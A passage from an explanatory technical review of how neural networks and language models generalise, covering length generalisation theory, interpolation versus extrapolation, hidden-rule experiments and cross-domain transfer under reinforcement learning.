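where k is the number of positions and T_j is the module in position j. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P · log(P/Q) over all modules. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If there were only two modules, and sort came first in half of the training sequences but in 90% of the test sequences, the divergence for that position would be 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A second measure, D_pair, compares how often each pair of modules occurs side by side.

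Accuracy fell steadily in both kinds of network as D_pos increased. Biased sampling also reduced the number of different sequences in the training data, in one case from 360 to 50. Correcting for this made the effect of position on the string operations smaller, but it was still clear. Step-by-step networks trained on one sequence length did well only on similar lengths, where the modules occupied similar positions.

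Equivalences can harm step-by-step networks as well. On the string operations, these networks sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results and then the right final answer. On the random letter tables, which allow no such shortcuts, final answers and complete solutions were equally accurate. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a network carried out the steps it wrote down.

The controlled results come from three-layer transformers, though twelve-layer ones behaved similarly. Fine-tuned language models also did better when the training data contained equivalents.

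### Why some tasks generalise to longer inputs

Length generalisation also varies greatly from task to task, and a conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, explains much of the variation. It uses RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They either change each position separately, like an MLP, or gather information from earlier positions that meet a condition, like attention. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A transformer that implements a RASP program may still need different weights for each input length, mainly because RASP allows unrestricted calculations with positions. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed RASP-L, a restricted version, so that one set of weights can work for every length.

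According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, and the solution must have a short program in RASP-L. The training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Copying a sequence has such a program if all the symbols are different, but not if symbols repeat. When they are all different, as in "a c d b", the program looks in the original for the symbol it has just written and writes the one that follows. After writing c, it finds c in the original and writes d. This works for any length. When symbols repeat, as in "a b a a b", the last symbol written may occur in several places, followed by different symbols. The program would then have to work out that it is writing, say, the fourth symbol and find the fourth symbol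 of the original. RASP-L does not allow such calculations with positions.

Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained to copy up to 40 different symbols copied 50 perfectly, but networks trained to copy sequences of two repeating symbols failed on longer ones. Networks also generalised to longer inputs when counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol and sorting. Like copying different symbols, these tasks have short programs in RASP-L. Addition and parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) have no simple program in RASP-L, and networks did no better than chance on either task when the inputs were five or more symbols longer than those in training.

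Zhou and colleagues made the conjecture more convincing by using it to improve results on addition, as well as to sort known results. They attached matching letters to the digits of a sum, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7", and had the network write the answer from right to left as "b1 a9". The network could then find the next two digits by their letter instead of their position, and work out the carry from the column it had just written. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits made no errors. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on such sums until the training data contained carries of every length.

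For parity, writing the running result after each 1 had a similar effect. However, when the intermediate steps themselves required a complicated program, networks did worse than without them.

### What has been proved, and the part played by positions

Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore used a more precisely defined language, C-RASP, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Its programs count the positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare the counts, and combine the results with "and" or "not". For example, a program can decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the counts. No C-RASP program can compute parity, because none of these operations can determine whether a count is odd.

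Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that sees the correct output for every input up to length n/2 and chooses a transformer that reproduces all of these outputs with the lowest possible complexity penalty. If the task has a suitable C-RASP program, then for every sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length n. This works because the penalty leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms, and the learner rules out each wrong one once it has seen inputs long enough to reveal a mistake.

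Huang and colleagues showed that some tasks have no program by bounding how much information must pass from the first half of an input to the second. For any task the theorem covers, a message of at most C · log N bits is enough, where N is the length of each half and C is a constant. Copying an arbitrary string of N binary symbols requires all N bits. For any constant C, N exceeds C · log N once N is large enough, so no program can copy strings of every length. Long addition has no program for similar reasons.

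Position encodings matter in two ways. First, learned absolute encodings give each position its own vector, so training only on positions 1 to 50 leaves the vector for position 51 untrained. Both research groups therefore placed short examples at random points in a longer window. Second, the theorem limits how a solution can use positions. A program can look a fixed distance back, for example at the previous symbol, or use a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, but it cannot do the unlimited matching of positions that copying repeated symbols requires.

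A C-RASP program that uses a repeating pattern of positions can decide whether a string made only of the letter a has even length, but no C-RASP program can do so without positional information. The theorem covers transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, so it does not apply to the distance encoding that Jelassi and colleagues used to extend addition to fifteen digits.

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They trained networks on strings of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. Networks with absolute encodings generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that no program exists. One of the four seems trivial to a person, since it only requires checking whether the last letter other than e is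 a b. These results strongly support the theory, because complexity measures not designed for transformers predicted them much less well.

The theorem gives no practical figure for how long the training inputs need to be, and real training differs from the idealised procedure. Even when a task has a short program, a network may not generalise to longer inputs. Sorting has a one-line program, but some networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists of 16 numbers failed on longer lists, possibly because training lists of a single length were not diverse enough. Zhou and colleagues likewise saw no generalisation in counting when all the training sequences were the same length.

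The conjecture also does not require networks to contain the programs used to predict their success. However, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) have since extracted short programs from some small networks that generalise, in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

### Building a split that tests what it claims to test

Researchers soon questioned how SCAN divides its commands into training and test sets, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the data set does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

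Every part needed in the test should occur in training, in a way that makes its use learnable in principle. The designer should look for the held-out part in the training outputs as well as the inputs, since the difference between "turn left" and "jump" came from the outputs. Adding a few combinations that contain the held-out part to the training data in stages also helps. If the score then rises gradually, as it did for "jump", the network is probably relying on similar examples more than on a rule.

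The designer should compare what combinations of operations compute, not just their names, by running all combinations on the same random inputs, grouping those whose outputs agree and keeping each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In the study by Pruthi and colleagues, changing the threshold moved accuracy from 4% to 84%, so results for several thresholds are more informative than results for one. Each module should also appear in each position and beside each neighbour about equally often in both sets. Otherwise, a low score may reflect unfamiliar positions instead of an inability to combine modules.

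*ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details in how COGS writes its logical formulas strongly affect the scores. A fair test would therefore express the same meanings in at least two notations. If the ranking of the networks changes with the notation, the original test was partly measuring how well they handled the notation.

Tests of generalisation to longer inputs should use training examples that vary in length and cover every position in the window, so that untrained position vectors cannot cause a failure. The longer inputs should deliberately include hard cases. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so a network can do well on random 50-digit sums but fail when a carry runs through the whole number.

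As with new domains, the lengths used to choose a network's settings should be separate from those used for the final score. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on lengths up to 50, chose settings that worked up to length 100, and counted only inputs longer than 100 as the test. Inputs longer than 50 and up to 100 therefore influenced the choice of settings, even though the networks did not train on them.

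## Telling a learned rule from similarity to training examples

A network can do well on unfamiliar inputs, including new combinations of operations, because they resemble training examples, without having learned a rule. Some critics go further and claim that networks only ever interpolate. Interpolation can mean predicting the output for a new input from the outputs of similar training inputs. It can also mean predicting the output for any new input inside the convex hull of the training inputs, in which case prediction outside the hull is extrapolation.

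### Inside or outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. For numbers on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in at least one direction. More dimensions mean more such directions, so a new point becomes very unlikely to fall inside the hull.

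*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.

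The same problem appears inside trained networks. One standard network, trained on about a million photographs, represents each image by 512 numbers. When Balestriero and colleagues picked 10 of these numbers at random, 90% of new photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. If extrapolating means falling outside this hull, a network that classifies new photographs well is extrapolating almost every time, so the definition is of little use for predicting when a network will fail.

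Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the hull looks empty only because the data are curved. A point halfway along an arc is between the arc's ends if you follow the curve, but it lies off the straight line joining them and so outside their hull. To flatten such curves, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and then reconstruct it. The layer had 128 numbers, but four to eight were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space.

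Compressing data into fewer dimensions can also make a point appear to lie inside the hull of the others. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but Balestriero and colleagues found that common methods for plotting high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions put some corners inside it. Whether a point is inside the hull therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

Bonnasse-Gahot also concludes that the hull is the wrong criterion. Closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, especially in the better networks. Prediction by similarity would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because unusual images are harder to classify. Separating the two explanations requires inputs for which similarity and the rule give different answers.

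### Two ways to fail outside the training range

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, proposed a simple task of this kind. The learner has to copy binary numbers. All the examples are even, so they end in 0, and the test is 11111. In informal trials, adults consistently answered 11111.

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, describes a four-digit version with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and a hidden layer between them. Given 1111, the network generally returned 1110. The correct value for the last output unit was always 0 during training, so training only pushed that unit towards 0. The other three output units learned to copy, but this didn't train the last one to copy, because the weights into each output unit change according to that unit's own error. The output units share the hidden layer, but each must learn separately how to use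 it.

A similar problem occurs on the input side. Training changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it leads from. The last input was always 0 during training, so the weights leading from it kept their random starting values.

To test whether the network failed only because its last output unit had never produced a 1, Marcus trained another network to copy a binary number or to invert it, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, depending on an extra input. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit numbers but to copy only the even ones. Its last output unit had often produced a 1 during training, yet the network still could not copy 1111.

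The answer 1110 fits the training data. A person who answers 1111 assumes that all columns follow the same rule, but nothing in this network's design favours that assumption. Other designs do favour it, such as a network in which one input carries the whole number and a single weight connects it to the output. If that network learns a weight of 1 from even numbers, it also copies odd numbers.

Marcus's argument does not directly apply to transformers, because they use the same weights at every position. *When Can Transformers Reason With Abstract Symbols?* proves that, given enough training data, transformers generalise to symbols missing from training on a large family of tasks about relations between symbols. It also proves that ordinary fully connected networks fail on these tasks.

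ReLU networks fail in a different way when an input is larger than any in training. Along a straight line away from the origin, each ReLU unit eventually stays either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output that changes at a constant rate. From then on, the network's output also changes at a constant rate, because it is a sum of the units' outputs.

The predictions of any such network must eventually follow a straight line, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens almost as soon as the training range ends. For an idealised, infinitely wide network with two layers, they proved that the slope of the predictions at distance t from the origin differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation in the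 predictions outside the training range.

Suppose a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1, and beyond x = 1 its predictions follow a straight line with slope 2, the slope of the curve at that point. It predicts 5 instead of 9 at x = 3 and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10, even though its error inside the training range could be almost zero.

Xu and colleagues found that networks could extend linear functions correctly if the training data covered every direction from the origin. The networks often failed if one input was constant throughout training. Marcus's copying task has the same gap in its training data, because copying a digit is a linear function but the last digit never varied.

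Designers can also build a suitable non-linear operation into the network. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic function correctly, although a four-layer one did not. Building in the operation helps when designers already know what kind of function to expect, but it means they have supplied part of the rule themselves.

### Recovering a hidden entry of a rule

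Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a task in which similarity always gives the wrong answer. The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that produces the next row. Here, each new cell is the parity of the old cell and its two neighbours, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The rule is a table with eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the network's output during training wherever that pattern occurred.

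Suppose the hidden entry is 111, for which the correct output is 1. The other seven entries are:

| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

The three nearest patterns all vote for 0, the nearest five vote for 0 by three to two, and all seven by four to three. Giving closer patterns more weight does not change the result. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights at distances one, two and three, the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 equal 3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃, which cannot be positive when closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones. The same argument works for every entry, because changing one cell always changes the parity. Gray proves similar results for decision trees and for a common form of kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted measure of similarity.

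The hidden entry still affects the training data one step later. Suppose the row is 0011100, with zeros on both sides. The next row is 0101010, and its middle 1 comes from the hidden pattern. If the network wrongly predicts 0 there, training does not correct it, but the network's next input is 0100010. To compute the third cell of the following row, the network then uses 100, which gives 1, instead of 101, which gives 0. Because 101 is not hidden, this second mistake counts as an error in training. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step leaves the hidden outputs undetermined, while two steps determine all of them.

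Training has to trace this error back to the earlier prediction. In what Gray calls soft unrolling, the network's next input is the probability it predicted for each cell, such as 0.3, so a small change in the prediction slightly changes the later error. Hard unrolling first rounds each probability to 0 or 1. Gray counted a run as successful if its accuracy on the hidden patterns reached 70%. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

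| Rule and training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, 1 of 8 entries hidden, soft, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| Parity, 1 of 8 entries hidden, soft, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 entries hidden, soft, 50 epochs | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 entries hidden, hard | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |

Networks trained on single steps scored 63.1%, about the same as always giving the more common output. This supports the explanation that the useful information comes from later steps. On a third rule, hard unrolling succeeded in 10 of 60 runs in which a vote among the three nearest patterns gave the wrong output, so soft unrolling is not essential.

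The first two rows of the table do not cover the same entries. All eight successes at 50 epochs came from hiding 010 or 101, and Gray did not repeat those two with longer training. For the other six entries, successes rose from 0 of 60 to 47 of 60. All ten runs succeeded for each of 001, 011, 100 and 110, but only four of ten succeeded for 111 and three of ten for 000.

A missing entry in a table of zeros and ones has only two possible values, so a network can get it right by luck. Four successes in ten on 111 would be weak evidence of a learned rule by themselves. The change from 0 of 40 correct to 40 of 40 on the four reliable entries is much stronger evidence, because these networks first gave the answers that similarity predicts and then, with longer training, the correct ones.

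The five-cell rule gave more reliable results, probably because 24 visible entries constrain the hidden ones more than seven do. When Gray hid 16 of the 32 entries, no run succeeded. The proof that similarity fails applies only to parity, so similarity may explain some of the accuracy on the five-cell rule.

Gray also fitted a polynomial to two of the networks that had recovered the parity rule, and reported zero error. This adds little evidence, since a polynomial with eight coefficients can reproduce any table with eight entries.

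Gray's result is compatible with Marcus's. No training example in Marcus's copying task favours a last digit of 1, whereas two steps of Gray's automaton rule out the wrong value of the hidden entry. Gray's transformer inferred something that its training data implied but did not show. A defender of the interpolation claim could call this interpolation in a broader sense, because similarity methods often worked when Gray applied them to the network's final representations. But the network had to combine the three cells to build those representations, so the broader claim does not imply that a network can only handle inputs similar to its training examples.

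### Chains with one pair of operations held out

Gray's second experiment used seven operations, including XOR and OR, on whole numbers from 0 to 63. XOR compares two binary numbers and writes 1 wherever their digits differ, and OR writes 1 wherever at least one digit is 1. The network received five numbers, a, b, c, d and u. The first four satisfied (a op₁ b) op₂ c = d, and the network had to identify the two operations and then calculate the result with u in place of c.

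For example, suppose the numbers are 9, 3, 6, 14 and 1. In binary, 9 XOR 3 is 1001 XOR 0011 = 1010, or 10, and 10 OR 6 is 14. The operations are therefore XOR and OR, and the final answer is 10 OR 1 = 11. The network also has to write the intermediate result. Gray trained a small transformer on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair, with three runs each.

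Accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8%, and the averages for individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Nearest-neighbour prediction and a simple fully connected network scored 0% on every pair. Kernel regression averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 18.2%. For XOR followed by OR, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 29.1% when the training examples no longer included intermediate results.

Gray also replaced c and d with numbers that fitted a different second operation. The network then named the new operation in 77% to 100% of cases, which is good evidence that it had learned to identify operations from the relevant numbers. But these baselines are easy to beat, because they work directly on the five numbers without looking for operations. A stronger baseline first estimated a table for each operation from the training chains, then tried every pair. It scored at least 99.2% on all seven held-out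 pairs for which Gray lists results, while the transformer scored between 11.6% and 73.2%. The training data therefore contained almost all the information needed to solve these pairs, and the transformer used only part of it.

Together, the experiments are good evidence against the claim that transformers cannot in principle go beyond similarity between inputs. The parity experiment provides the strongest evidence because it is the only one in which relying on similarity is certain to fail. The paper is a single-author preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

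Gray does not claim that large language models recover unseen rules in this way, let alone often. Text contains many more indirect clues than rows of cells do, but the clues in text are less consistent. In the parity experiment, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%, because before that the network's other mistakes obscured the effects of a wrong guess. Gray suggests that language models might have a similar threshold in each subject, so their ability to infer unseen rules would depend on how well they already know the subject. Nobody appears to have tested this.

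## Testing transfer in language models

Gray controlled all of the network's training data and so could leave out one entry of a rule. Outside researchers don't control a commercial language model's training data, and usually cannot tell whether it included a given question. To test transfer, they can either write questions that are unlikely to have been in the training data or train a model themselves on data they know.

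### Altered and newly written problems

GSM8K is a widely used collection of school maths problems. Its questions and answers have been on the web since 2021, so a good score could partly reflect memory. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Every version needs the same steps, so a model that works through them should score about the same on all versions. In further tests, the researchers added one or two clauses that made the problem harder, or a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

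| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

A model that has memorised a method can still use it when the names and numbers in a question change, although memorised answers no longer help. The effect of this change was small and is hard to separate from chance. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the new versions. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those happen to be slightly easier, every model's score on them would be higher. Scores also vary between sets of 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard deviation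 between sets was 3.4 points, and its original score was less than two standard deviations above the average. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their own statistical test, but acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov.

The irrelevant statement had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. Almost every number in a school problem matters, so using all of them usually works, but it fails when a number is irrelevant. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra statement,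 helped some weaker models but not the others.

The results for extra clauses are harder to interpret, because even a model that reasons correctly is more likely to make a mistake on a longer problem if it is unreliable. They also differ greatly between models. Accuracy more than halved for Gemma2-9B, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, lost only two points. The decline was therefore a weakness of particular models in 2024, not of language models in general. Even o1-preview lost almost 19 points when the irrelevant statement was added, although it did much better than GPT-4o on that test.

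Counterfactual tests keep the procedure but change an assumption that almost all the training data share. In base nine, for example, a carry occurs at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 17 is 63. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven pairs of tasks and checked separately whether the models had understood the changed assumption. Accuracy in the unfamiliar version was usually above chance but well below accuracy in the familiar one. Changing the assumption makes memorised answers and practised habits less useful. Lower accuracy does not show that a model lacks the general rule, because a person who understands place value also makes more mistakes in base nine. The models are now old, but the design still works for any task with a convention that the tester can change.

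The most direct approach is to write new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on about a thousand problems that people had written in the style of GSM8K and that were kept private. Some families of models scored up to eight points lower than on GSM8K. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the text of the GSM8K questions, as expected if they had memorised some of it. The strongest models showed little or no drop. New problems rule out memorised questions but can still be of a very familiar kind, so these models' results are good evidence of transfer to new examples but weak evidence of transfer to a new domain.

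### Models trained on known data

Researchers who choose all the training data know what is missing from it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. Shifting moves the first letter to the end. The models had to write the intermediate string before the final one, a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning. For example, a model told to rotate APPLE and then shift it should write NCCYR, then CCYRN.

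The models made no errors on familiar pairs of operations. When the researchers trained the models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, which was shifting twice, only 0.01% of the outputs were completely correct. The intermediate string was always right, but the final one was almost always wrong, as if the models had continued with a pair they knew.

Models trained only to rotate and then shift produced the opposite pattern when the task was to shift and then rotate, with every answer right and every intermediate string wrong. The two sequences are composition equivalent, meaning they give the same result, so the models could write out the familiar procedure and still reach CCYRN. Their correct answers are therefore no evidence of a new combination. In another test, models trained only on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding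 or dropping letters to make four.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and breaks down when test problems differ from those patterns. In a blog post, Sean Goedecke criticised the paper for drawing its conclusions from a model with about 600,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The revised paper partly addresses this objection by including models of up to three billion parameters trained from scratch, and two existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the letter tasks. The larger models failed in similar ways.

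A better objection is that the training data had too little variety. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to favour learning two reusable operations over three separate procedures. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* that transformers could handle many new combinations of random token replacements when they had trained on a wider variety of combinations and wrote out each intermediate result. The models of Zhao and colleagues also learned the missing pair quickly once about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data contained it, so they may already have learned most of what it required. Training on a single string length has the same weakness, since networks trained that way to count or sort also tend to fail on other lengths.

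The paper's theorem bounds the test error by the training error plus a term proportional to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. When none of the test examples could have occurred in training, as with new combinations, this distance has its maximum value of 1. The bound therefore allows a model to fail on every new combination, but does not predict that it will fail on any.

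Commercial models differ from these models in training data as well as size, having been trained on explanations of many procedures and many combinations of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings lack the richness of natural language. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a question about leap years to which a language model gave a self-contradictory answer. When the reporter tried the question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answered correctly. One question is little evidence, but it illustrates the risk of generalising from one model to another. The controlled experiments do establish that writing out intermediate steps is not enough for a network to combine operations in new ways.

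### Whether training in one domain helps in another

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this teaches general skills, training in one subject should also improve performance in others.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that check answers and can generate an almost unlimited number of new problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on one category of problem and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. The paper lists these gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, meaning percentage points. Other transfers were weaker or negative. For instance,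 training on algebra lowered accuracy on a set of abstract grid puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a less even pattern in another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained separate copies on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 different types. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

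| Training domain | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Maths improved almost as much after training on logic as after training on maths, while logic and puzzles each improved substantially only after training on that kind of problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics but much less material like the logic problems and puzzles, so any practice in reasoning could bring out its existing mathematical ability. An experiment by Stojanovski and colleagues also suggests that transfer depends on the starting model. The same kind of maths training raised accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by 9.7 points for their Qwen model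 but only 1.1 for a Llama model of similar size.

Some of these gains may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. An automatic checker usually looks for the answer in a particular place or form and marks a correct answer as wrong if it cannot find it. A model that solves half of all maths problems but presents only half of its correct answers in the required form scores 25%. If training on logic teaches it to use that form every time, its maths score doubles without any improvement in maths. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a separate reward for correct formatting and attribute part of the rapid early rise in reward to it. Their result tables count only accuracy, but formatting can still affect accuracy if unreadable answers count as wrong.

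The figures from Yang and colleagues show signs of this effect. Their science test, GPQA, normally offers four possible answers, so guessing should give about 25%. The model began at 8% to 11%, probably because many of its responses contained no answer that the checker could read. Training on maths raised its accuracy only to 19.6%, still below the guessing rate, so more readable answers could account for the whole nine-point gain. A general improvement in formatting cannot explain the gain on the logic test, because training on logic raised accuracy to 97.7%, while no other domain raised it above 33%.

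Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, examined the confound directly. They found that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.6% before training on MATH500, the maths test on which Yang and colleagues recorded a starting score of about 40%. The studies used different settings, but this gap of about 30 points is larger than any of the maths gains in the table. Yin and colleagues then separated reasoning errors from correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer. After reinforcement training on maths, accuracy rose by 8.2 points to 79.8%, with reasoning errors falling by 7.0 points and formatting errors by only 1.2. Training therefore did improve reasoning, but the gain was much smaller than the 18 to 26 points that Yang and colleagues reported.

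Yin and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary conversation. The prompts had no correct answers, and a second network, called a reward model, scored each response according to human preferences. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 79.2%, almost as high as after training on maths. On HumanEval, a programming test, both models gained about 24 points, although the maths prompts contained almost no programming. Training on maths transferred much less well to conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses to open-ended requests, the model trained on conversation won 61.2% of comparisons and the one trained on maths won 29.9%, up from 4.3% before training.

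If training on conversation improves performance in maths as much as training on maths does, the maths training probably taught little new mathematics. More likely, both kinds of training helped the model make better use of what it had already learned. The error analysis covers only MATH500, though, so better formatting could still account for part of the gain in programming.

### Imitation and reinforcement

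Reinforcement learning may transfer better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by people or other models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models and found that many that did well in maths had gained little in other domains. They then trained Qwen3-14B on maths alone with each method. The model kept or improved its other abilities after reinforcement learning but often lost some of them after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations more. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised model imitated another model's solutions while the reinforcement-learning model learned from its own attempts.

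The supervised models of Yin and colleagues also did poorly. After one was trained on worked maths solutions, its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 65.8% on MATH500 and from 43.4% to 10.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. But the GPQA score is again far below guessing, and the same model became almost twice as accurate on the AIME, a harder maths competition. The model therefore probably lost part of its GPQA score by failing to finish with a readable answer, not by forgetting science.

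*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS and two other tests of new combinations, where the researchers knew exactly what the fine-tuning data contained. Reinforcement learning helped only modestly. On the SCAN commands with the longest outputs, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 11.9% after supervised training and 18.5% to 23.4% after reinforcement learning. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks had reached 20.8% on the long commands in 2017, so pretraining on vast amounts of text brought no clear advantage.

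Supervised models tended to repeat combinations that were frequent in training. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency and ranked correct answers first more often, but the two kinds of model did about equally well when allowed many attempts. The supervised model could often already produce the correct answer, so reinforcement learning mostly changed which answer came first. This fits the results on maths, although Yin and colleagues found that their reinforced models stayed ahead of the untrained model even with 32 attempts per problem.

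### Combining familiar parts of a task

A web agent has to handle many page elements at once, such as search boxes, forms and menus. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated web pages by combining ten simple components and tested two models on 100 tasks for each number of components. As that number rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19% and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%.

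More components also mean more chances to make a mistake, so success rates would fall somewhat even if the difficulty of each component didn't depend on the others. If a model handles each component correctly with independent probability p, it completes a task with n components with probability pⁿ. A success rate of 85% with three components implies that p is about 0.947, which predicts 65% with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation predicts 92%. Both models did far worse than predicted, so the components evidently interfered with each other.

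| Model | Three components | Eight components | Eight, if errors were independent | Eight, with decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% | 88% |

The last column comes from a procedure that divides the page without changing the model's weights. The model chooses a smaller goal, copies out the part of the page that matters for it, and proposes an action. A program tries the action on a simulated copy of that part, and the model can try again if the action fails. The successful actions then serve as examples when the model returns to the full page. With this procedure, both models came within about four points of the prediction for independent errors. This suggests that most of the loss came from presenting everything at once, though the match may be partly a coincidence because the components are not equally difficult.

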